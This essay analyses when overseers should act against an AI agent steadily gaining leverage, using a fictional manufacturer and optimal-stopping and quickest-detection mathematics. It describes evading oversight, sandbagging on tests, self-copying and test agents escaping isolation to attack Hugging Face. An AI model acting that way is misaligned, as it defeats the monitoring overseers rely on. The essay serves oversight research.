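# When to act against an AI system that is gradually gaining power

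## What the decision is and why its timing is hard

An organisation that hands work to an AI system also hands it some influence, and that influence usually grows with the work. At first the people in charge can easily take the work back. Later they may be unable to, and they may only then get the evidence that they should have. Statisticians study problems of this kind as optimal stopping, the mathematics of when to stop gathering information and act. Political scientists study them in preventive wars and among the allies of a rising dictator.

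Suppose a manufacturer lets an AI system order its office supplies. The system does this well, so by the second quarter it chooses suppliers, by the third it writes most of the code behind the payment system, and by the fourth the directors read its advice before every meeting. A small team reviews the system each quarter. In one review, the team finds an order to a vendor nobody had approved, with a sensible explanation attached. In another, they find a two-hour gap in the logs, which a server fault could explain. Later they notice that the system behaves slightly better on days when they test it. None of this is conclusive, and the system saves the company a lot of money.

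The *agent* is the party whose power is growing. Here it is the AI system; in comparable cases it is a ruler, a state or a chief executive. The *overseers* are the people who can still restrain the agent if enough of them act together. Here they are the directors, the finance chief and the engineers who hold the passwords. *Leverage* is what one side can withhold from the other or make the other lose. In the first quarter the company has nearly all the leverage, because it can quickly cancel the subscription. A year later, cancelling would also stop the payments, which gives the agent leverage even if it would never use it. The *window for action* is the period in which action by the overseers still has a good chance of working, and the *point of no return* is the date after which they can no longer change the outcome.

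The overseers can make two errors. They can raise a *false alarm* by acting against a harmless agent, and the company then loses everything the system was doing for it. Or they can act too late. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) illustrates both errors with the red stop button beside an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button. He died ten days later. But anyone can press the button without cause, and the sudden halt can injure people.

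A disputed case of the first kind has already occurred with AI. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, citing a demonstrated way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and global access returned only on 1 July. The company argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. The government was worried about misuse by people rather than an agent gaining power, but stopping a system on disputed evidence has the same kind of downside in both cases.

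It is hard to tell which error is more common. Perez used two language models to code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept. That share doesn't establish that people usually act too late, because a collection of harms leaves out every system that somebody stopped in time or stopped needlessly.

### Three curves

The agent's leverage, the evidence about it, and the chance that a move against it succeeds all change while the overseers wait. The table gives invented numbers for an agent that really is dangerous.

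| Quarter | Work that only the agent can do | Overseers' probability that it is dangerous | Chance that a move succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 98% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 95% |
| 3 | 35% | 8% | 85% |
| 4 | 55% | 15% | 60% |
| 5 | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| 6 | 85% | 60% | 10% |

Overseers who wait until danger is more likely than not will act in the sixth quarter, when the move fails nine times in ten. In the second quarter it would nearly always work, but if their 4% estimate is well judged, 24 out of 25 such moves would be against a harmless system. The *threshold for acting*, the probability of danger at which acting now becomes better than waiting, lies somewhere between these two levels of suspicion. It also depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. The overseers also do not know that their case is the one in the table. A harmless agent could become just as indispensable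 while their suspicion stays around 4% for years.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe something close to two of these curves. They define a gap as capability (what AI systems can consequentially do) minus control (the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems). The gap widens if capability grows faster than control. They caution that neither quantity has an agreed scale, and that a widening gap does not prove that control has become inadequate, because the safeguards may have margin to spare. The gap does not separately account for what the overseers have found out so far, which their decision also depends on.

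How fast leverage grows is less obvious than the table suggests. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who follows an AI system's advice a fraction ε of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Messages that flatter or build dependence raise ε in proportion to 1 − ε, and ε decays when such messages stop. In the simplest equation of this shape, ε grows each round by η(1 − ε) − δε, where η is the strength of the messages' effect and δ is the rate of decay. With η = 0.2, δ = 0.05 and a starting value of zero, ε reaches 0.20, 0.35, 0.46 and 0.55 in the first four rounds and eventually levels off at 0.8. The largest increase comes in the first round, when the reviewers know least. If the messages stop after the fourth round, ε takes about 14 more rounds to halve. Other values would change the speeds, and the model is deliberately oversimplified,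 since it leaves out the person who listens to the advice and then forms a different plan.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a model in which people's autonomy stays stable until AI capability reaches about 0.85 on the model's scale, then collapses into dependency. If dependence really works this way, a year of reviews that found no problem is weak evidence about the next quarter. The threshold is derived from equations rather than observation, but the loss of skill behind it has some clinical support. After endoscopists had worked with AI for 12 weeks, their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn cancerous, fell by 21% when they worked without it. In the same model, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of their capability, so overseers have some control over how quickly they lose the chance to act.

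### The point of no return

It can become too late to act well before anything dramatic happens. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that people should plan around the day they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk, rather than the day of the visible takeover, which might come years later. A plan is only worth making if it takes effect while it can still change the outcome.

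Kokotajlo gave three examples. In the first, a very capable agent is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it and rivals will soon release their own. In the second, weak AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third, persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that nobody can get governments to take the risk seriously. No AI system governs anyone in these examples. For the manufacturer, the date might be the day in the fourth quarter when the finance chief dismisses the last two employees who could run purchasing by hand.

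A commenter objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of possible interventions. For example, how long a dropped one-kilogram ball can still be stopped depends on the net. The ball gains 9.8 kg·m/s of momentum each second, so a net that holds up to 49 kg·m/s works for the first five seconds, and one twice as strong works for ten. Kokotajlo agreed, and replied that the post had always meant the influence of some particular "we". The commenter still doubted that real influence is simple enough for anyone to identify such a point.

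That doubt about predicting the exact deadline for acting seems right, but the practical advice still holds. Overseers don't need an exact date if they know that the deadline comes before the open takeover and depends on their own tools. For example, a company that keeps a manual purchasing team has more time to act.

The date also differs from one overseer to the next. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and treat it as relative to who holds it and at what level. By this definition, the purchasing manager may have lost control in the third quarter while the directors keep theirs into the fifth quarter. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it, and that this can happen with AI far less capable than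 superintelligence.

Acting before the point of no return often means acting before there is any attack to respond to. In international relations, *preventive action* means acting now because the other side will be stronger later, though no attack is imminent, while *preemptive action* means acting first because an attack is believed to be imminent. Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in 1967 is the usual example of preemption, and its bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 of prevention. If the manufacturer's engineers catch the agent copying itself to an outside server, shutting it down is preemptive and few people would object. At the quarterly reviews, the manufacturer faces the preventive question, which is much more uncomfortable because the case for acting rests largely on a trend in leverage and the agent may have done nothing wrong. The manufacturer also has time to bargain,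 and models of preventive war deal with when a bargain can hold. An agent that gains power gradually may never need to attack, so the manufacturer may never see the imminent attack that would make the decision easy.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a version of the same problem, because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by over 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma".

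Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures. Some rules, for instance, apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more compute when people run them, so training compute may be the wrong thing to measure. But waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed, possibly for a long time. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, that pre-release results predict real-world behaviour poorly, and that developers keep much of the relevant information private.

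Even a record with few warning incidents may not make the decision easier. A more capable system can better predict which attempts at gaining power people would detect, and may make only the attempts it expects them to miss. In that case, as Perez points out, a fall in the number of warning incidents would mean only that the risk had become harder to see.

Acting too early carries a somewhat different risk for the manufacturer than for a government. A government that moves too soon may be stuck with a bad rule, whereas the manufacturer's directors would mostly lose a good system, and might get it back next quarter if they had kept the contract. How early the directors can reasonably act therefore depends heavily on how far they could undo the step.

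### One agent, or a whole society

Much of the recent worry concerns a process with no agent to act against, unlike the situations discussed so far. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose its influence through the ordinary, incremental adoption of AI, without any coordinated power-seeking.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They think it matters more that these systems depend on people. States depend on taxpayers and soldiers, and about 60% of US economic output goes to paying for labour. Once AI does this work better and more cheaply, that dependence disappears, along with much of the pressure to look after people. People also can't rely on one system to correct another, because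 companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising. People might stay wealthy but lose their say, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, or they might become unable to meet basic needs, which the paper terms absolute disempowerment.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) states that gradual loss of control does not come from a single agent causing a single defining event. The manufacturer's directors can order its system withdrawn, but a society drifting into dependence on AI has no single system to switch off, and a firm that pulls back from AI alone loses ground to competitors that do not. There may not even be a dangerous system, since every system could be doing what its users ask.

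Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. Societies in them slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although the history of technology is full of conflict and resistance. The objection is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider resistance but expect competition to displace those who resist. Whether it does must depend on how early people resist and how much power they still have, so timing matters here too.

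The two cases can also merge. Bengio and colleagues note that applications across healthcare, finance and education rely on a small number of models. If ten thousand companies let copies of one model handle their purchasing, each board would see only a useful assistant with a few oddities, not what the copies were doing across all the companies.

### Where things stand in late 2026

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do much of the leading laboratories' research. Methods for aligning and monitoring them are imperfect. In July 2026, as Perez recounts, some 1,200 OpenAI agents under test, meant to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet. Seven hundred of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without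 knowing where it came from, and OpenAI needed four more days to trace it to its own agents. Before that incident, the nonprofit evaluator METR had studied agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that those agents plausibly had the ability and motive to set up a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that keeps working on its own without anyone knowing. That is still far short of an irreversible takeover.

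Real reviews can be as inconclusive as the manufacturer's. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI doing AI research. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and coarse to be strong evidence, and partly because the argument missed ways research might speed up substantially. This criticism of the argument did not settle how dangerous the models were.

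Better evidence came in November, after METR had spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Humans still directed the work, and in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The public got METR's independent estimate about a year after the faster pace began.

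## How much evidence to require before acting

How sure the overseers need to be depends on how much they can still achieve by acting. In the simplest case, the manufacturer's directors meet only once and must either move against the agent or leave it in place for good.

The company's decision depends on four numbers. Let p be the probability that the agent is dangerous, s the probability that a move against a dangerous agent succeeds, L the loss if a dangerous agent stays unrestrained, and C the loss from a false alarm. C applies only if the agent was harmless, which assumes that the company loses nothing of value when it gives up a dangerous agent's services.

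If the directors leave the agent alone, they expect to lose pL. If they move, they can lose in two ways. With probability 1 − p the agent was harmless, and they pay C. With probability p(1 − s) it was dangerous and the move failed, and they lose L anyway. Moving is therefore better when

(1 − p)C + p(1 − s)L < pL.

Subtracting p(1 − s)L from both sides leaves (1 − p)C < psL, and solving for p gives the threshold for acting:

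p > C / (C + sL).

Suppose C is 20 and L is 100. Early on, when s is 0.9, the threshold is 20/110, or 0.18. Later, when s has fallen to 0.2, it is 20/40, or 0.5. The directors should accept much weaker evidence early on because a late move achieves less, so they need a stronger suspicion to justify the same risk of throwing away a good system. This difference doesn't depend on the quality of early evidence.

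Statisticians use the same rule at the last step of a test. In *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models*, Liang (2026) accepts a hypothesis if its probability is at least a/(a + b), where a is the loss from wrongly accepting it and b is the loss from wrongly rejecting it. The overseers' version replaces b with sL, because sL is the loss that a move can be expected to prevent.

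Applied to the six quarters of the manufacturer's story, the rule gives an awkward result.

| Quarter | Suspicion | Threshold if L = 100 | Threshold if L = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 17% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 4% | 17% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 8% | 19% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 15% | 25% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| 6 | 60% | 67% | 29% |

With L at 100, the directors' suspicion rises every quarter but never reaches the threshold. If they apply the rule afresh at each meeting, they will never act against an agent that really is dangerous. Still, no single decision is a mistake, given what they knew at the time and given that a disaster is only five times as bad as a false alarm. With L at 500, their suspicion falls just short of the threshold in the second quarter, and they act in the third, when the move still works 85% of the time.

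The rule also depends on what counts as a cost. If the company lost the 20 whether or not the agent was dangerous, the condition would become p > C/(sL). The early threshold would rise only to 0.22, but the late one would rise to 1, so the directors would have to be certain that the agent was dangerous.

### Adding the option to wait

The directors can usually wait for another review. By then they will know more, but any action they take will be less effective. They can weigh this tradeoff using backward induction, which means finding the best choice at the last review and then working backward through the earlier ones.

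This example has three dates. The directors initially put the probability that the agent is dangerous at 0.2. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 at the first date, 0.7 at the second and 0.2 at the third. Between dates, a monitor gives a warning with probability 0.8 if the agent is dangerous and 0.2 if it is harmless. C and L are still 20 and 100.

The odds that the agent is dangerous start at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A warning is four times as likely from a dangerous agent as from a safe one, so it multiplies the odds by four, and a quiet period divides them by four. One warning therefore raises the probability of danger to 50%, and two raise it to 80%. One quiet period lowers it to 5.9%, and two lower it to 1.5%. A warning and a quiet period cancel out, leaving the probability at 20%.

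At the last date the threshold is 0.5.

- At 80%, moving costs 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 68, and leaving the agent alone costs 80. The directors move.
- At 20%, moving costs 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 32, and leaving it alone costs 20. They leave it.
- At 1.5%, they leave it, at an expected loss of 1.5.

At the second date they have seen either a warning or a quiet period.

- After a warning, moving costs 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 25. If they wait, a second warning is as likely as not, so they expect 0.5 × 68 + 0.5 × 20 = 44. They move.
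- After a quiet period, moving costs 0.941 × 20 + 0.059 × 0.3 × 100 = 20.6. If they wait, a warning comes with probability 0.235, and they expect 0.235 × 20 + 0.765 × 1.5 = 5.9. They wait, and in fact they will never move, because a late warning only brings them back to 20%.

At the first date, the chance that a warning will come is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.32 × 25 + 0.68 × 5.9 = 12, compared with 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 18 from acting immediately and 0.2 × 100 = 20 from never acting.

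The directors might also wait for two warnings, which would raise their belief that the agent is dangerous to 80%. The probability that the agent is dangerous and gives two warnings is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128. Acting this late stops a fifth of those cases, so the loss from danger is 100 × (0.2 − 0.0256) = 17.44. The probability that the agent is harmless and gives two warnings is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032, and acting against it in those cases adds 0.64 to the loss. The total loss is 18.1.

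| Plan | Expected loss | Chance of a false alarm | Chance that a dangerous agent stays unrestrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 20 | 0% | 20% |
| Act at once | 18 | 80% | 2% |
| Act at the second date if there is a warning | 12 | 16% | 8.8% |
| Wait for two warnings | 18.1 | 3.2% | 17.4% |

Acting against an agent after a single warning is clearly best here, although half of the actions taken this way target a harmless agent. Waiting for a second warning is barely better than doing nothing, because by then acting usually fails.

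Compared with acting at once, the best plan also lets a dangerous agent through more than four times as often. It reduces the expected loss from false alarms by 12.8 and adds 6.8 in expected harm. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a pause in AI development, during which people learn how to make later systems safer. The pause lowers the chance of catastrophe exactly when it removes more future hazard than people face while they learn. In that model, learning as early as possible is not always best, because stronger systems can make safety research more productive and knowledge gained later has less time to go out of date.

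Now suppose the window for action closes sooner, and a move at the second date succeeds with probability 0.3 instead of 0.7. After a warning, moving costs 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 45, slightly more than the 44 from waiting. The best waiting plan then costs 0.32 × 44 + 0.68 × 5.9 = 18.1, and acting at once, at 18.0, just beats it. The directors would be moving on a 20% suspicion before the monitor had told them anything. (A temporary hold that kept the later move effective would spare them this choice.)

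In that last case, where s = 0.3, the now-or-never threshold is 0.4 and a single warning raises the directors' estimate to 0.5, yet waiting is still slightly better than acting. The now-or-never rule is exact only when there is no later chance to act, so applying it at every meeting can make overseers act slightly too soon.

### Wald, Shiryaev and Poor

The general theory of when to stop gathering evidence and decide goes back to a test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025) explains the test with a coin that favours either heads or tails by a known amount. After each toss, the tester calculates how many times likelier the results so far are under one hypothesis than under the other, and takes the logarithm. The tester accepts the first hypothesis if the logarithm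 rises above an upper limit, accepts the second if it falls below a lower limit, and otherwise tosses again. If the two limits are equally far from zero, the tester stops once heads lead tails, or tails lead heads, by a fixed number. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

The monitor in the example works like such a coin, with a warning counting as heads. If the overseers stop at a lead of two, they will be wrong in one case out of 17 and will need 2.9 periods on average. Waiting for a lead of three reduces the errors to one in 65 but takes 4.8 periods on average. In Wald's problem, each observation costs the same and the final decision works equally well whenever it is made, but the manufacturer's move is less likely to work the later it comes.

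Wald's coin also never changes, whereas an agent might start out harmless and become dangerous later, after an update or once it has enough leverage. The mathematician Albert Shiryaev studied this problem, called quickest detection, in the 1960s. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) sets out the solution. The overseers want to minimize the probability of a false alarm, meaning one raised before the change, plus a penalty for each period of delay after it. If the change has the same chance of coming in each period, given that it hasn't come yet, the best rule is to raise the alarm as soon as the probability that it has already happened reaches a fixed threshold b. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 1 − b.

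The updating has one more step than Wald's. Suppose a harmless agent has probability ρ of turning dangerous in each period. Before applying Bayes' rule to the new evidence, the overseers raise their probability that the agent is dangerous from p to p + (1 − p)ρ. With ρ at 5% and the monitor from the example, that probability never falls below about 1.8%, however many quiet periods pass. From there, three warnings in a row raise it to 22%, 59% and then 86%. Overseers would react far too slowly if they assumed that the agent was either dangerous from the start or never would be. Ten quiet periods would lower their probability from 20% to about one in four million, and the same three warnings would raise it only to about one in 65,000.

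How low the threshold should be depends on how harmful delay is. Liang proves that a larger delay penalty always leads to an earlier stop, and also to a lower threshold whenever the best rule has a threshold form. In one example, the change arrives at a rate of 0.05 per unit of time and the penalty for a false alarm is 1. If the penalty per unit of delay is 0.5, the overseers should stop when the probability that the change has happened reaches 17%. With a delay penalty of 1 the threshold is 7%, with 2 it is 3%, and with 5 it is 1.1%. The probability would reach that last threshold after about a fifth of a time unit, even with no informative evidence. If delay were that harmful, it would be more sensible not to deploy the agent.

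So far, every period of delay has carried the same penalty, which fits badly when an agent's leverage compounds. *Quickest detection with exponential penalty for delay* (Poor, 1998) uses a penalty that grows exponentially instead. If the first period's penalty is 1 and each later period's is β times the last, a delay of d periods has a total penalty of (βᵈ − 1)/(β − 1). With β = 2, delays of one to four periods have total penalties of 1, 3, 7 and 15.

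Poor solved a version of the problem that needs no prior probability. The classical tool for this version is the CUSUM test, which keeps a running score that rises with incriminating evidence, falls with reassuring evidence and never goes below zero. With the example's monitor, a warning adds 1.39 (the logarithm of 4) and a quiet period subtracts 1.39. Poor's optimal test also adds log β every period. With β = 2 that is 0.69, so a warning adds 2.08 and a quiet period subtracts only 0.69, which means it takes three quiet periods to cancel one warning instead of one. With β = 4, quiet periods would not lower the score. Poor also found that when the harm from delay grows this way, the ordinary CUSUM test can do arbitrarily worse than the optimal test.

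*A Note on Sequential Detection with Exponential Penalty for the Delay* (Beibel, 2000) shows for continuous time that the best rule in the Bayesian version is a simple modification of Shiryaev's. The overseers still track the odds that the change has happened, but they give more weight to the possibility that it happened long ago. Suppose losses double each quarter, and two boards each think there is a 20% chance that their agent has turned dangerous, which is odds of 0.25. The first board thinks that if the change happened, it happened a quarter ago, so it doubles its odds to 0.5. The second thinks it would have happened a year ago, so it multiplies its odds by 16, to 4, and should be much quicker to act.

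Poor's penalty is the closest match in this literature to compounding leverage, but it fits only the early quarters. In the manufacturer's table, the chance of success falls by 3, 10, 25, 30 and then 20 percentage points from one quarter to the next. With L at 100, those are also the expected losses from each quarter's delay if the agent is dangerous. They roughly triple at first, then level off and shrink, because after the point of no return there is little left to lose by waiting. Poor's formula allows β below 1, for losses that level off, but it doesn't allow a switch from compounding to leveling off.

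*Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) shows that exponential penalties are a special case of risk-sensitive control, in which the decision-maker tries to avoid unusually bad outcomes as well as a high average penalty. So a cautious board could reasonably use Poor's rule even if the damage grew linearly.

### A theorem on early alerts for AI agents

Something close to this theory is already used to monitor AI agents for less serious failures, such as an unresolved customer complaint or a botched software call. *When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that follows a conversation or an agent's task step by step and decides whether to warn that it will fail. The operator sets a number α between 0 and 1, and a higher α puts more weight on being right and less on being early.

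The accompanying theorem concerns an ideal monitor that always makes the best choice. If two operators watch the same events, the one who sets a higher α never stops earlier than the other. The proof is by backward induction. A higher charge for delay can't make any later position more attractive, so continuing loses value relative to stopping. Stopping therefore remains right wherever it was right before, and becomes right in some new situations. As a result, the operator who cares more about delay stops first, or at the same time.

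The theorem is useful for the overseers because it allows the payoff from stopping to differ from date to date, so it still holds when s is falling. To check this with the three-date example, suppose each date that passes without a move adds 1 to the loss. Acting on the first warning then gives a loss of 13.7 and is still the best plan. If each such date adds 4, the plan's loss is 18.7, and the directors should act at once.

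The guarantee requires a constant penalty per step and does not extend to a monitor that learns its policy from data. Baidya and colleagues tested their learned monitor, and it mostly behaved as the theorem would suggest, with rank correlations between α and stopping time of 0.94 to 0.998 across five datasets. Its best accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, so it is plausible to assume that a warning would be right 80% of the time for ordinary failures.

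It is unclear whether an agent gaining power would give early warning. In the failed tasks, only 5% to 11% of the steps were highly relevant to the failure, and the first of them typically came 59% to 84% of the way through. If dangerous agents follow a similar pattern, the warning that the best plan depends on may not come in time. The monitor also learned from hundreds or thousands of finished tasks with known outcomes, and nobody has comparable data on AI takeovers.

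### Objections to the numbers

The most obvious objection is that the starting probability is invented. The manufacturer has no record of similar cases to help it choose between 20% and 2%, and with a 2% prior the first warning raises the directors' estimate to only 8%. The CUSUM test doesn't use a prior. Instead, the overseers decide how often they can tolerate a false alarm and accept the resulting delay in detection. With the example's monitor, an alarm set at a score of two net warnings would go off about once in 30 periods if the agent stayed harmless, and would catch a newly dangerous agent after 2.8 periods on average. Raising the threshold to three would reduce false alarms to one in 135 periods but increase the average delay to 4.5. This is more honest than inventing a prior, but the overseers still need to know how often the monitor warns about harmless agents and about dangerous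 ones, and they can measure only the rate for harmless agents.

A deeper version of the objection concerns s, the probability that a move succeeds. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for thinking people could not easily shut down a dangerous AI system needs substantial further assumptions and evidence. If Thorstad is right, acting early is much less urgent. Suppose s is 0.9 at all three dates. The expected loss is then 8.5 if the directors act on the first warning and 9.1 if they hold out for two. Since waiting adds so little to the loss, they could insist on fairly strong evidence. The argument for acting on weak evidence is therefore only as strong as the evidence that s falls over time.

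L is even harder to estimate, because it covers events that have never happened. But the directors may not need to estimate it. They can rearrange the rule to find the ratio of L to C above which a move is worthwhile, (1 − p)/(ps). In the third quarter, with suspicion at 8% and s at 0.85, that ratio is 13.5. The directors then only have to decide whether an unrestrained dangerous agent would be more than about 13 times as bad as losing a good one, and they may agree on that even if their estimates of L are very different.

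The arithmetic stops being helpful if L is practically infinite, as some will argue it is because the loss might include human extinction. With C at 20 and L at a million, the threshold at s = 0.9 is about two in 100,000. The directors would have had to cancel the agent when it was ordering paper clips, and every other company would have had to cancel its own.

I don't think there is a purely mathematical way out of this, but two corrections help.

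L should count only the harm that this move would prevent. If other companies run copies of the same model, cancelling one contract would prevent very little of the harm from a worldwide disaster. If the losses can be astronomical, the benefits of a harmless system can be too, and those benefits belong in C.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) treat the probability of an AI catastrophe as highly uncertain and find that even a low probability justifies large spending on safety. If nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, a benevolent planner may even prefer not to develop the technology. That preference can reverse if human welfare can grow without limit, because the gains in the best scenario may then outweigh the loss of everything in the worst, but the planner would still spend heavily to lower the risk. A board can't settle how to value such extremes in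 a quarterly review, and if it includes them in its calculation, they will largely determine its decision before it looks at any evidence.

The agent itself may keep changing. Shiryaev's rule allows for one change at a random moment, with known behaviour before and after. An AI supplier may replace the underlying model several times a year, and Baidya and colleagues note that their monitor may need refitting when the agent changes. The warning rates the directors measured in spring may be wrong by autumn. Two warnings may also share a cause. If the same server fault produced both the gap in the logs and the odd test results, the second warning adds no evidence, and the directors should stay at 50% rather than go to 80%. An agent that can influence its own warnings is a more serious problem, and none of these models covers that case.

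### What survives rough numbers

The exact thresholds clearly don't survive. A board that announces that it will act at 18% and not at 17% is fooling itself.

The effect of a closing window depends much less on the numbers assumed. In terms of odds, the now-or-never rule is to act when p/(1 − p) > C/(sL), so when s falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the required odds rise by a factor of 4.5, whatever C and L are. Two directors who disagree about how bad a takeover would be should still agree on that factor. The result that more harmful delay calls for earlier action is just as general, since both Liang and Baidya and colleagues prove it without particular numbers.

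Acting on the first warning can also remain the best plan when one of the guesses is far off. With everything else in the example fixed, it is best for any starting probability between about 7% and 32%, and for any L between about 30 and 188. These ranges are narrower if several guesses are wrong together. For example, with a starting probability of 30% and L at 150, the directors should act immediately rather than wait for a warning.

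The quality of the warning matters more than the prior probability that the agent is dangerous. If a dangerous agent triggers the warning with probability 0.6 and a harmless one with probability 0.4, the plan's expected loss is 18, the same as acting at once, so the directors gain nothing by waiting. With a monitor that poor, they would do better to improve it than to argue about the prior.

The decision is also sensitive to the chance of success at the second date. Waiting is better than acting at once if that chance is above 0.325, and worse if it is below. Unlike the prior or L, that chance can be partly found out by the directors, for example by trying to run purchasing for a day without the agent.

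## Estimating how long the agent can still be stopped

Switching the agent off for a day would show the directors which work stops at once, but it would miss problems that take longer to appear. Payroll may run only at the end of the month and tax filings once a quarter, and a backlog that does no harm in a day may halt a production line in three weeks. So the directors should also go through the agent's tasks one by one and ask how long the company could manage without each.

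They then need to know who else could do the work. An employee who last placed an order by hand a year ago will be slow at it. A rival product may run on the same underlying model, which doesn't help if they distrust the model itself. The convincing test is to have the substitute do the job for a week.

An AI system also needs chips, electricity and credentials, meaning the passwords and keys that let it into other systems. The manufacturer controls only the credentials. A cloud company owns the chips and pays for the power, so the review team should find out whom to call there and how fast that person could act on a Sunday. The team should also check whether the agent can create new credentials, because if it can, revoking the known ones may achieve little.

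Physically cutting the agent off might take an hour, but deciding and preparing to do it takes much longer. Someone has to write the proposal, the directors have to agree, the lawyers have to confirm who has the authority, and the engineers have to separate the agent from the ordering system without losing the orders. This process may also start late, as it did in the Hugging Face intrusion, when OpenAI had no reason to shut its agents down until it knew they were responsible.

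A single reading of any of these is hard to interpret. Having three people who can run purchasing by hand may be plenty if there were three last year, and a bad sign if there were nine. Suppose the manufacturer's team took these readings at the start of the first two quarters.

| Measurement | 1 January | 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that stop on a day without the agent | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| How long people could run purchasing by hand before production suffers | 23 weeks | 20 weeks |
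| Time to get a replacement working after a switch-off | 6.5 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Employees who can revoke the agent's credentials | 5 | 4 |
| Time from a proposal to the switch-off itself | 6 months | 6 months |

### The last safe decision date

For the manufacturer, a shutdown works if people can run purchasing by hand for longer than it takes to get a replacement working. On 1 April, they could run it by hand for 20 weeks and a replacement would take 8, which leaves a margin of 12 weeks. The margin was 16.5 weeks in January, so it is shrinking by 1.5 weeks a month. At that rate it will reach zero on 1 December, the last day on which switching the agent off would still work.

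The directors have to decide well before then, because their decision takes six months to have any effect. The last safe decision date is 1 June, in the second quarter, when they put the probability of danger at only 4%.

Now suppose the margin starts shrinking twice as fast in April, by three weeks a month. It then reaches zero on 1 August, so the directors should have decided by 1 February, two months before the team took the second set of readings. They thought they still had two months to decide, but the faster pace halves the time until the margin reaches zero without shortening the lead time.

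Small errors in the estimated rate also matter. If the true rate is somewhere between one and two weeks a month, the last safe decision date could be as late as 1 October or as early as 1 April, the day of the measurement. The margin also may not shrink steadily, since dependence could stay flat for a year and then jump. The directors would be sensible to plan for the early end of the range, at least for steps with few drawbacks.

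One such step is to shorten the lead time. If the engineers keep a current list of the agent's credentials and rehearse the separation, and the directors can meet within a week, the lead time might fall from six months to two. That would move the last safe decision date from 1 June to 1 October, even though the agent would be growing just as fast. Paying two employees to stay in practice at purchasing would also help, by slowing the loss of margin.

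### What people can withhold and what they can damage

The manufacturer's list covers one company. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a bargaining model to answer the same question for people in general. In the model, people have leverage because the AI depends on what they supply and because they can impose losses on it if cooperation breaks down.

People and the AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share x, and the AI uses the rest to pursue its own goal, producing κ units of output from each unit of resources. It produces this much only if people get enough to keep up the labour, institutions and infrastructure that it relies on. Otherwise its output falls to a fraction θ of what it would have been. θ therefore measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it can produce nothing without people to 1 if it can produce just as much without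 them. In this part of the model the AI doesn't care about people, and leaves them resources only when that serves its own goal.

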